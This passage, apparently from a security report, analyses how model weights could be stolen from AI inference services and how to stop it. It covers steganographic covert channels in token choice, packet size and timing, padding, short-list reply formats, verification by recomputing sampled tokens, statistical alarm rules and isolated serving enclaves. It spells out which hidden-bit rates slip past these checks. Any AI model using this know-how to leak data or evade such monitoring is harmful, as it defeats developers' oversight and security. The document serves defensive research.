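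Under the guideline, a covert channel's bandwidth is "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because closing the slowest channels can make a system much slower for honest users. The guideline recommends that a system be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds.

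By that standard, a public text service fails badly. The service described earlier, which sends 2.9 million tokens a second, could carry between 0.9 million and 4.4 million hidden bits per second in its choice of words. But a leak of 100 bits per second would be almost harmless to model weights, since 1 TB would take about 2,500 years to leak. The thresholds suit small secrets better, but they are permissive even for those. At the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in just over four minutes.

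A device from the same literature could help with the inbound crossing, where a diode lets no confirmations back out. If a crossing allows confirmations, malware on the secure side can leak data through their timing, with a quick one meaning 0 and a slow one meaning 1. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed putting a buffer between the sender and the secure system. The buffer stores each message and sends the confirmation itself, so the sender normally can't see the secure system's response time.

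The malware can get around a simple buffer by refusing to take messages until the buffer is full. Each new message then has to wait for the secure system to remove an old one, so the malware controls the delay again. The Pump adds a random delay to every confirmation and bases the average delay on the secure system's most recent response times. If the secure system slows down, the sender soon slows down too, so the buffer rarely fills. One deliberately slow response hardly changes the average.

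Kang and Moskowitz calculated that this cuts the covert channel's capacity to less than 1/n of what it was, where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. If a confirmation takes at least a millisecond, malware could send up to 1,000 bits per second without the Pump and fewer than 10 with a 100-message buffer. For one strategy, in which the malware signals through the average, they judged that the bound still held but didn't fully prove it.

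The Naval Research Laboratory finished a hardware version of the Pump in January 2004. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, who worked there, reported in *The Pump* that about 60 were in use at Defense Department sites, at a price of $3,000 each. An AI developer could use such a device to confirm that prompts have arrived, but not to send replies, because the Pump lets out only confirmations and a chatbot has to send text.

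### What eavesdroppers learn from streamed replies

A thief who watches the network between the gateway and the users can receive data hidden in the size and timing of packets, without a user account or control of the gateway. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size or timing.

Even an honest server can leak information about its replies through packet sizes. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes an attack that researchers at Ben-Gurion University reported to the company. In one streamed reply about Portugal, the packet with "Port" was 95 bytes long and the one with "ug" was 93, so an eavesdropper could work out the length of every token. The researchers then used a language model to guess the words from the lengths. They said that in ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29 percent of replies and infer the topic of 55 percent.

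McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to recognise conversations on a single topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They asked 28 commercial models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed in more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the resulting traffic. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent on a measure of how well it found the target conversations without false alarms. They projected that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. This is a large extrapolation from their data, in which nearly half the conversations were on the topic.

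Several providers responded by adding padding. Cloudflare had already added a field called "p" containing a varying number of characters. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, OpenAI added a similar field called "obfuscation", Microsoft's Azure cloud service copied it, and Mistral added its own "p" field. McDonald and Bar Or also list a fix by xAI and say that some other providers declined to act or never answered.

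They tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini, which resisted them more than most models did:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Padding of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its padded service.

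Other researchers disagree about how well these defences work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes grouping and padding as largely effective against existing methods of reconstructing conversations. In the same month, Zhang, Wu and colleagues reported in *NetEcho* (2025) that they had recovered about 70 percent of the information in conversations with medical and legal chatbots. They had examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. Their attacker first questions the same chatbot many times to collect examples, which is probably easier with a specialised chatbot than with a general one.

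Padding also leaves the timing of the traffic visible. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task about 85 percent of the time. With all size information removed, it was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own machines, so traffic from a busy commercial service would probably be harder to classify.

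In all these studies, the server leaks by accident. A compromised server could deliberately encode data in the sizes and timing of its packets, and an accomplice at an internet provider could collect that data from thousands of customers' replies. McDonald and Bar Or describe sending equal-sized packets at a fixed rate as strong protection, but say it uses much more bandwidth and adds long delays.

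### Padding against a tight output limit

Padding and output limits conflict. Cloudflare's example stream contains 47 characters of text and 136 characters of padding. At that ratio, padding would use up nearly three-quarters of an output limit if it counted towards it.

It matters even more which machine writes the padding. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a documentation page for programmers, describes the company's padding as random characters. If an inference server wrote such padding, a thief could undetectably replace it with encrypted weights. At the average length in Cloudflare's example, about 19 characters per token, random letters and digits could carry 100 bits per token. Cloudflare's padding is safer because it always runs through the alphabet and the digits in the same order, so only its length could carry data. That is still about 5 bits per token, several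 times what a thief could hide in the words.

Sending at a constant rate has the same weakness on a larger scale. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, with a busiest hour at three times the average rate, would have to send 3 TB a day, 2 TB of it padding. If the padding came from inside the isolated network, a thief could replace it with stolen data and take out 2 TB a day without delaying any customer's reply.

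The developer should therefore add the padding outside the isolated domain, after the meter. The gateway can pad what it sends to users, where bandwidth is plentiful. OpenAI lets customers turn off its padding to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

This leaves messages unpadded between the crossing and the gateway, so a thief who controls the gateway can see the size of each one. The outer half of the crossing could pad every message to a standard size with zeros, which carry no data, but any slow cable that serves as a last safeguard would then have to be fast enough to carry the zeros too. For example, a 500-token reply compressed to 1.45 bits per token is about 91 bytes. Padding every such reply to 250 bytes would require a cable nearly three times as fast, and a thief who got past the meter could use all of that speed.

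### Answers from a short list

Once the format and timing are fixed, a reply can carry information only through its words, and for some services a developer can restrict those too. If the model may only choose one of k answers, a reply carries at most log2(k) bits. The crossing stores the list of answers and sends out only the number of the chosen one, which the gateway turns back into words. This limit holds however sophisticated the malware is, and doesn't require the developer to detect anything.

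With eight labels, each reply carries 3 bits. A million replies a day then carry 375 kilobytes, so 1 TB would take more than two million days to leave the network. The next table compares this with other formats. The invoice form in the table has a date within one year, an amount up to 100,000 with two decimals, one of eight currencies and one of 1,000 suppliers.

| What the reply contains | Bits per reply | Days to send 1 TB, at a million replies a day | At a billion replies a day |
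|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight labels | 3 | 2,670,000 | 2,670 |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | 6.7 | 1,200,000 | 1,200 |
| Ten search results in order | 22 | 367,000 | 367 |
| An invoice form | 45 | 179,000 | 179 |
| 500 tokens, natural text at 1.5 bits per token | 750 | 10,700 | 11 |
| 500 tokens, any token allowed | 8,500 | 940 | 0.9 |

The number of replies matters as much as their format. If a service sends a billion replies a day, each limited to one of eight labels, a thief who compressed the weights 14-fold could get them out in about 190 days.

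When answers are short, other channels account for a larger share of the information a reply can leak. A label chosen from eight carries 3 bits, but if a thief can also choose among 1,024 moments to send it, the reply carries 13. A random identifier beside the label would carry 58 times as much as the label. Returning an error instead of a label also conveys information, because it acts as a ninth answer.

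Many business services could work this way. A social network that checks posts for banned content needs only a category for each post. Banks screen payments for fraud with a score, and a help desk could use a label to send each complaint to the right department. Explanations are harder, but a bank that turns down a loan could choose from 50 standard reasons, which adds 5.6 bits. Forms work well as long as every field has a fixed set of values, but a single free-text "notes" field would bring back most of the problem.

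Chat can't use fixed reply formats, because people want answers that nobody wrote in advance. Coding can't either, because a guard can check a program's syntax, but the model still chooses the names, the comments and the order of many steps, often over thousands of tokens. An agent with a small, fixed set of actions is a partial exception. If it chooses among 20 actions at each step, its choices over a 100-step task carry 432 bits. But most customers want agents that can write emails, search the web and edit code, which requires free text.

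Services that can choose their replies from a short list are often the ones that least need a frontier model. For example, a cheaper model outside the isolated domain can already sort complaints. This format is probably most useful for hard judgements with short answers, such as whether an order for synthetic DNA looks dangerous.

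## Checking replies by recomputing them

Chatbots and coding assistants need free text, so a compromised server can always hide some data in its choice of words. Nobody can reliably find that data by reading the text, but anyone who knows the seed can work out which word the model should have chosen. In the earlier example, the seed led to "grey" after "The sky was", so a server that writes "dark" has either made an error or ignored the seed.

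In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues adapted recomputation to defend against weight theft. A trusted server with its own copy of the model reruns a random selection of past requests with the same seeds and flags any token the model should not have chosen. To avoid detection, a thief hiding weight data in the replies must choose from the few tokens that hardware running the model correctly might have produced with that seed, rather than from all the tokens the model might plausibly have written.

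### From the log to a score

The check starts with a log of every request that records the prompt, the reply, the seed, the settings, and the exact versions of the model and its software. The inbound and outbound crossings could write this log by copying each prompt and reply as it passes. The inference server can't be trusted to write it, because a compromised server could send one reply and record another.

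The trusted server then picks replies from the log at random, because a thief who could predict its picks would hide stolen data in the other replies.

The trusted server checks each chosen reply by giving the model the prompt and the logged reply together as input. In a single prefill pass, the model computes the probabilities for the next token at every position, based on the logged words before it. The server then applies the seed at each position to find the token the model should have chosen there, and compares it with the log. Because the model always continues from the logged words, one early difference doesn't affect the later comparisons. If the server generated the reply again instead, a tiny rounding difference could make it write "The cat sat beside" where the log has "The cat sat on the mat". The two versions would then continue from different words, and the rest of the comparison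 would be meaningless. The prefill pass also takes less time than writing the reply did, because prefill is faster than decode.

Because honest servers also produce some mismatches, each mismatch needs a score. In the method that lays the candidate tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, rounding differences slightly move the boundaries between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues estimate the probability that such a shift produced the logged token, using a bell curve centred on the value from the seed. Suppose the curve's standard deviation is 0.01. With a seed value of 0.62, "dark" is practically impossible, because its part of the line begins 18 standard deviations away, at 0.8. With a seed value of 0.795, the model should still choose "grey", but "dark" begins only half a standard deviation away and gets a probability of 31 percent. For the Gumbel-Max method, the score depends on how close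 the logged token came to being chosen.

### Why honest servers disagree

The mismatches come from the rounding differences described earlier, which depend on the order of the additions. For example, a calculator that keeps three digits turns 100 + 0.4 into 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to explain why the order of addition changes with the load. When a request runs alone, the software splits the sum between two parts of the chip, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). When other requests keep both parts busy, one part adds all four numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), splitting the model over a different number of chips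 also changes the results.

Rounding may affect mixture-of-experts models more. These models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, and a small change can send the token to a different one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found three to four times as many mismatched tokens in two such models as in two ordinary ones, though they warn that four models are too few to show the cause.

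Rinberg and colleagues measured how often honest replies diverge by requesting 1,000 replies to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini, all with the same seed. They arranged the replies in a tree that branches wherever two of them differ. At about 95 percent of the points in the tree, every reply that reached the point continued with the same token, and most of the other points had two continuations. When they repeated the test with a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8 percent of the points had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a busy commercial service runs its models, and the developer can partly control how that is done.

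### How much a thief can still hide

If the check accepts only one token at a position, a thief who wants to pass has no choice there and can hide nothing. If it accepts two, the thief can hide one bit. Over a whole reply, the limit is

hidden bits ≤ Σ log2(number of acceptable tokens at each position)

For example, if 490 positions in a 500-token reply have one acceptable token and the other ten have two, the reply can hide at most 10 bits. Without the check, it could hide 150 to 750 bits, based on the earlier entropy estimates. The limit applies however the thief encodes the data, so the developer doesn't have to guess the method.

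Rinberg and colleagues tested the idea on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. The models wrote up to 500 tokens per prompt. The check classed a token as safe if it had a good score. It classed a token with a poor score as suspicious if the token ranked among the model's most likely tokens, for instance the top eight, and as dangerous otherwise. They added the ranking because about 0.1 percent of the largest model's honestly generated tokens received the worst possible score.

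They calculated that, for that model, a thief could get less than 0.5 percent of the channel's full capacity past the check, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. If a service sends 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The check became slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens. Kezins (2026) found in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that unusual prompts cut the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold, depending on the model.

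The 200-fold figure compares the check with no protection, where a thief can send any token and hide about 17 bits in each. A thief who already writes plausible text hides only 0.3 to 1.5 bits per token. The check cuts this to 0.5 percent of 17 bits, or 0.085 bits, so a theft that would take this thief one year without the check would take about 3.5 to 18 years with it. The check is still worth having, but this slowdown is far less than 200-fold.

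Rinberg and colleagues, however, expect the real leak to be well below their limit. To reach that limit, an outside accomplice would need to know almost exactly which tokens the check accepts at each position, which requires something close to a copy of the model.

The rate of false alarms is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1 percent, while its list of contributions gives it as 0.01 percent. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At 0.01 percent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token replies would contain a token wrongly marked as dangerous, compared with over 99 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

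### How many replies to check

If a fraction p of all replies contain stolen data, the chance of finding at least one among n randomly chosen replies is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When one reply in a hundred is bad, checking 460 replies is enough to find at least one bad reply with 99 percent confidence. Rinberg and colleagues also calculate that finding a hundred with the same confidence takes 12,460 checks, in case the developer needs more evidence than a single bad reply.

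These numbers are small for a large service. At 2,000 bytes per reply, 1 TB a day is 500 million replies. A thief who filled one in a hundred of them with stolen data, at 17 bits per token, could take about 5 GB a day, but 460 checks would almost certainly expose the theft. A thief who used only one reply in a million would probably escape those 460 checks but would get only half a megabyte a day. The developer would still have a 99 percent chance of finding a bad reply by checking 4.6 million replies, less than 1 percent of the day's total.

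However, this arithmetic assumes that the trusted server detects every bad reply it checks. That is reasonable for gibberish, but a reply with two or three near-ties resolved wrongly looks like ordinary rounding error. The developer then needs a way to combine weak evidence from many replies.

### What the check depends on

With recomputation, the developer relies on the trusted server, the log and the seeds instead of the inference server. Rinberg and colleagues set out what each of these three must guarantee.

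The trusted server has to run the right code, but it reads the same prompts as the inference server, so a prompt used to break into one might also work on the other. The trusted server doesn't have to be fast, though, so it can run simpler software that rarely changes. A developer could also have separate teams run several such servers, or go back to a version of the software from before the break-in.

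The trusted server also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs its own output limit. It only has to send out a verdict for each check. At one bit per verdict, 5 million checks a day come to 625 kilobytes.

The log must record every reply exactly as it was sent, and nobody may change the log afterwards. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the data. An inspector can later demand the original data and compare it with the fingerprints. The design is for international agreements between parties that don't trust each other, but a developer could use it to monitor its own servers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers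 to need a few months to build a demonstration device, so the idea still needs testing.

The seeds have to come from outside the inference server. A compromised server that could choose its own seeds, or retry until it got a particular result, could leak data through replies that pass every check. Users shouldn't choose seeds either, since some may be accomplices. The inbound crossing could attach a fresh random seed to each prompt.

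Some ways of speeding up inference also weaken the check. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token to which the large model gives a high enough probability, even if the large model would have generated a different one. This leaves a thief more acceptable tokens to choose from. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test the check with speculative decoding, although many commercial services use it.

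Cryptography could in principle replace the trusted server with a mathematical proof that the model produced the reply. But *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 500-token reply would take about 15 days.

### Finding ordinary faults

Karvonen and colleagues used almost the same check, which they call Token-DiFR, on a more common problem. A company that runs someone else's model might store the weights in fewer bits to save money, or might have a bug it doesn't know about. For instance, a bug at Anthropic stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. During that time, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

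Token-DiFR measures how far the served token fell short of the one the trusted server would have chosen:

gap = (z_b + T·g_b) − (z_c + T·g_c)

Here b is the trusted server's token and c is the served one. As before, z is the model's score for a token, g is the random offset from the seed, and T is the temperature. The gap is zero when the tokens match, small after a near-tie, and large when rounding is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The method also caps the gap so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average.

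Karvonen and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts through three open models in nine configurations. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens matched when recomputed, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. The check could detect almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had cut the weights to 4 bits. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits.

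One test of Token-DiFR, similar to a slow leak, simulated a bug that chose 1 percent of tokens at random from the two most likely options. Token-DiFR detected the bug in a small Llama model. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it missed the bug when the honest comparison runs came from two generations of chip, because the wider range of honest results hid the bug. The check worked again when the chips matched or when the scoring gave more weight to rare large gaps.

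A trusted server with different chips and software is less likely to share the inference server's weaknesses, but its results also differ from legitimate replies more often, which makes it easier for a thief to hide stolen data in the differences.

The same researchers developed a faster check that compares the model's internal calculations instead of its words. It could detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens, but it wouldn't stop this kind of theft, because the internal numbers would still match if a thief did all the calculations correctly and then picked a different token.

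### Combining evidence from many replies

Rinberg and colleagues didn't specify how to turn token scores into an alarm. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, on simulated streams of 250 replies. The rule raised an alarm on 98 to 100 percent of the honest streams.

That is about what we would expect, because even if only 0.01 percent of honest tokens look dangerous, a stream of 50,000 tokens will contain about five. The rule also missed every stream from the less informed of two simulated attackers, who didn't know the seed. This attacker kept to words the model ranked highly, so the check marked the mismatches as suspicious but never as dangerous.

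Their own method looks at whole replies. It checks for mismatches at positions where the two leading tokens were far apart, because rounding rarely changes which token ranks first there. It uses seven thresholds for "far apart" and keeps a running total for each. The developer would learn very little from counting replies with at least one mismatch, since 41 to 87 percent of honest replies have one.

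Each total starts at 1. After every reply, the method multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply has a mismatch beyond the threshold and 0 if not, q is an upper estimate of how often that happens in honest replies, and λ controls how strongly the total reacts. For example, if q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5 and one without it halves the total. If 10 percent of replies have such a mismatch, the average factor is exactly 1, so an honest server's total has no tendency to grow. If the share rises to half, the total soon becomes very large.

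The alarm sounds when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. If the estimates of q aren't too low, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 0.5 percent, just as a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding $200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5 percent for the chance that the estimates are too low, so the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime is at most 1 percent.

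The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, chips and software stay the same as when the developer measured the honest rates. Every software update may require new measurements, taken on servers the developer knows to be clean. The prompts may also change, because a public service can't control what its users ask.

Against the less informed attacker, the new method worked very well. It detected all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and never fired on an honest stream. A better informed attacker, who knew the seed and could imitate honest rounding, was much harder to catch:

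| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose honest replies contain more mismatches for an attacker to hide behind.

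Even a few hundredths of a bit per token could be enough to steal a model over time. A service that sends 1 TB of replies a day at two bytes per token produces 500 billion tokens. At 0.03 hidden bits per token, a thief would get 1.9 GB a day and could copy a 1 TB model in about a year and a half, or in 38 days after compressing it 14-fold. But the thief would have to avoid detection the whole time, and the experiment covered only 250 replies, which such a service finishes in a fraction of a second.

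Calibrating the method on more data would probably make it more sensitive. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the rates for honest replies from only 125 replies per model. With so few, the method has to allow for an event occurring in 5.6 percent of honest replies even if it never occurred in the sample. With 125,000 replies, the figure would fall to 0.006 percent. More data wouldn't help against an attacker whose mismatches looked exactly like honest ones.

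These results suggest that keeping the seed from the attacker would help more. The inference server could commit to its scores for each token before it received the random offsets, or a separate machine could make the random choice. Both require an exchange with another machine for every token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker controlled the whole server, so a cautious developer should plan for an attacker who knows the seed.

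### Removing the rounding differences

If every honest server produced exactly the same tokens, a single mismatch would prove a fault. Replies that passed the check could not contain hidden data in their wording, and the calculation with 460 checks would apply even to the most careful thief. The developer would still need the log, the trusted server and the random selection.

Engineers can already make replies reproducible by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a 34 percent overhead, down from 61.5 percent for the first version of the technique. Zhao and colleagues found that a service could lose up to 74 percent of its throughput with large models. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible reply cut the throughput of everything running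 alongside it by 56 percent. The *Batch Invariance* documentation for vLLM, a widely used inference program, still describes the feature as a beta version.

Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so the software always adds numbers in the same order. This gave 15 to 324 percent more throughput than the older technique. It works best when the service is busy, since the dummy entries waste most of the chip's time when few requests are running. They tested reproducibility on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per reply.

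Their guarantee holds only when the chips, the software and the number of chips per model are identical. The kernels (low-level chip programs) in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* give identical results when the number of chips changes, but a trusted server with a different type of chip would still sometimes get different results.

### Checking before or after a reply leaves

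A developer can check a sample of replies after sending them, or hold every reply until it passes.

Checking replies after they are sent takes few resources and delays nobody, but any stolen data has already left by then. This matters little for weights, because a thief needs an enormous number of replies and the developer can step in long before the last one. Checking afterwards doesn't protect a small secret, however. At 17 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into 16 tokens, so an alarm a minute later comes too late to stop the theft.

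The developer also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down the accounts or machines involved, isolating and examining any server that keeps producing suspicious tokens, and asking users about unusual but possibly legitimate requests. They recommend grouping the flags under temporary pseudonyms, so that staff read people's conversations only when they have good reason.

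Holding replies until they are checked stops a bad one from getting out, but the developer then has to check all of them. If prefill handles tokens three to five times as fast as decode, checking a 500-token reply to a 100-token prompt adds 23 to 38 percent to the computation. For an agent that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, checking adds 84 to 91 percent, because the trusted server has to process the whole prompt again. Storing results between an agent's steps would reduce the extra computation.

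Users would also notice the delay. The trusted server could check a streamed reply in groups of about 25 tokens, but users would then wait half a second for each group plus the time to check it. False alarms also become more of a nuisance. If 5 percent of honest replies fail the check, the service has to regenerate at least part of one honest reply in 20.

*LLM-42* suggests an efficient way to check replies by recomputing them, although its purpose is reproducible output, not security. Zhao and colleagues' system generates tokens quickly, periodically checks them with a slower, reproducible calculation, and goes back to correct any that differ. If a trusted server did the slower calculation, it would determine every word that left the network. A compromised server could then no longer hide data in the wording, but it could still signal through the delays it caused unless the crossing out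 of the network fixed the timing of replies.

A developer worried mainly about weights could check a sample afterwards, and hold replies only from servers or accounts that have already raised suspicion.

### Why the protection doesn't multiply

The effects of recomputation and an output limit do not necessarily multiply. With replies compressed to 0.09 of their size, an output limit lengthens the theft of a 1 TB model from one day to 11. Recomputation lengthens it from one day to 200. Multiplying the two effects would give 2,200 days, or about six years.

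They don't, because both restrict the same channel. A thief who wants to pass the check can hide only 5 GB a day in the wording of honest-looking replies. Those replies fit under the output limit, because the developer set it high enough for honest traffic. The limit therefore doesn't slow this thief at all:

| Protection | Most a thief can take in a day | Time to take 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 1 day |
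| Output limit only | 90 GB | 11 days |
| Recomputation only | 5 GB | 200 days |
| Both | 5 GB | 200 days |
| Both, but recomputation fails | 90 GB | 11 days |

The output limit is still worth having, as the last row shows. Recomputation can fail if an attacker takes over the trusted server, alters the log or learns which replies the server will check. The limit still holds because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, it caps what a thief can take by any method. It also covers traffic that recomputation can't check, such as error logs and maintenance sessions.

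The limit also matters when recomputation works, because a thief who doesn't care about getting caught can ignore the seed and send stolen data as fast as possible until someone disconnects the service. If the thief has compressed the weights 14-fold, the limit gives the developer 19 hours to act on an alarm instead of 1.7.

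## Separate enclaves that hold weights only for serving

Recomputation and output limits work best on a network that rarely changes, but researchers on a laboratory's main network try new code every day, move data and partly trained models between machines, and need detailed records when an experiment fails. A developer can keep that work on one isolated network and serve customers from a serving enclave, a separate facility or network segment that holds weights only to respond to requests.

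### What becomes simpler

An inference server always does the same job, so the developer can approve a short list of programs, block everything else and leave the software unchanged for months. Few people need access, because nobody does research there, and the servers don't need email or the web. The outbound crossing carries little except replies, so the guard can enforce a narrow format, and the output limit doesn't have to allow for datasets or research results.

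Training fits less well into existing security rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most commonly used standards weren't designed for it.

Separating serving from research may benefit the research network even more than the serving side. Once customers' prompts go elsewhere, the research network no longer needs a connection for public traffic. But it still holds the weights, and a thief needs only one copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper co-written by a security company, warns that an insecure backup can defeat all the protections around inference.

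### More copies and slower updates

Every serving enclave adds at least one copy of the weights. Suppose a developer has one site with a 1 percent chance of a break-in each year, and splits it into a research site and five serving sites. If each of the six had an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of at least one break-in would rise to 5.9 percent. The split lowers the overall risk only if the six sites are, on average, more than about six times as hard to break into as the original. That seems possible for sites with so little software and so few people, but the developer can't assume it.

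Operators also have to move each new model into the enclave. A 3 TB model fits on one disk, so a courier can carry it, but the disk is another copy that someone has to guard and later destroy.

Software changes are also slower, because each one needs testing and approval first. The delay matters most for security patches, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to install promptly. That advice conflicts with keeping the software unchanged. A developer can reduce the conflict by running as few programs as possible, so that there is less software to patch.

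### Logs, crashes and remote repairs

Ordinary services send engineers a constant stream of logs. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 500-token replies handles 500 million requests. At one kilobyte of logs per request, its servers would produce 500 GB of logs a day, more than five times the 90 GB that the replies take up after compression. Even at a tenth of that size, the logs would use more than half as much of the output limit as the replies.

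The logs can stay inside the enclave, and only a summary has to go out. If the whole site reports 200 four-byte measurements a minute, such as temperatures, queue lengths and error counts, the summary comes to about 1.2 MB a day. A thief who controlled every byte of it would need more than 2,000 years to send out 1 TB.

A summary can show that servers are crashing but rarely why. Engineers usually investigate with a memory dump, a copy of everything a program held in memory when it failed. On an inference server, the dump includes weights, so it can't leave the enclave. Someone has to examine it on site or try to reproduce the fault outside, on a copy of the software with random numbers in place of the weights. A fault that appears only with the real weights and real customers' prompts could take a long time to find.

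Letting engineers log in from outside would be quicker but would open another channel. A remote screen session at 1 Mbit/s can carry 10.8 GB a day, about as much as nine thousand of those daily summaries.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

In August 2026, RAND proposed purpose-built facilities, which it calls secure inference data centers, to run trained models at SL5. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, but it now says developers can build these facilities with proven technologies. It recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so there is probably no working facility yet.

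The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, with diodes and formally verified protocols controlling what passes between them. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design obeys a stated rule in every case. For example, a proof might show that the outbound partition never sends two replies to one request and never sends more than 2,000 bytes. Engineers can't establish this by testing alone, since even a 64-byte message has 2^512 possible contents. Proofs become much harder as a system grows, which is one reason to follow RAND's advice and include only the features the facility needs.

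A proof covers only the rules someone wrote down. It can guarantee a reply's size, format and destination, but the reply could still contain "dark" where the model should have produced "grey". The facility would still need an output limit, and perhaps recomputation, if its users included a thief's accomplice.

Steve Comer of RAND and the engineer William Young described a very similar approach five months before the report. They used STPA, a method from safety engineering that starts with the losses the designers want to prevent and works towards rules for each part of the system. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, listed the steps involved in running an AI data centre, removed every step and feature they could, and then set rules for what remained. The table gives their five main decisions, with the likely effect of each on a service:

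| Topic | Decision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent | Users may wait a long time for a reply |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No web searches and few new features |
| Design | Custom, special-purpose | Higher design costs, less for an attacker to exploit |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Slower delivery of spare parts and new models |
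| People | Minimal presence on site | Fewer possible insiders, slower repairs |

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Most companies would probably begin this way, by taking an existing data centre and closing its openings one at a time.

The slides rule out networking, while RAND's summary of the report mentions "limited connectivity". The two are compatible if prompts and replies cross as simple one-way transfers and no machine inside can open a connection. An intelligence agency might send in 2,000 field reports in the evening and collect the summaries the next morning. This schedule leaves time to recompute every reply before release, and sending all replies together at a fixed hour removes most of the timing channel.

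RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Intelligence agencies have valuable secrets and are used to strict rules. Emergency responders may use the model only occasionally, and a state that tampered with its advice during a crisis would do great harm. RAND's design protects the model's integrity as well as its secrecy. Emergency response is still a less obvious use than intelligence, because responders need answers quickly. Pilots would show what such a facility costs and how often it fails.

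RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many other uses. A public chatbot would be impractical to run on an intermittent schedule, and a coding agent needs thousands of quick exchanges with outside tools.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues put the machines that can read the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks inside the wider isolated SL5 network. Training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals also need the weights, so they happen in weight enclaves too. A developer who wanted a separate enclave for serving would have to reserve a weight enclave for inference. The draft allows several weight enclaves at different sites, but no direct network link between them.

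Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run in a weight enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. When an AI model designs an experiment and writes the code for it, the code runs outside the enclave, in a confined part of the wider SL5 network. This keeps the newest and least tested software away from the weights.

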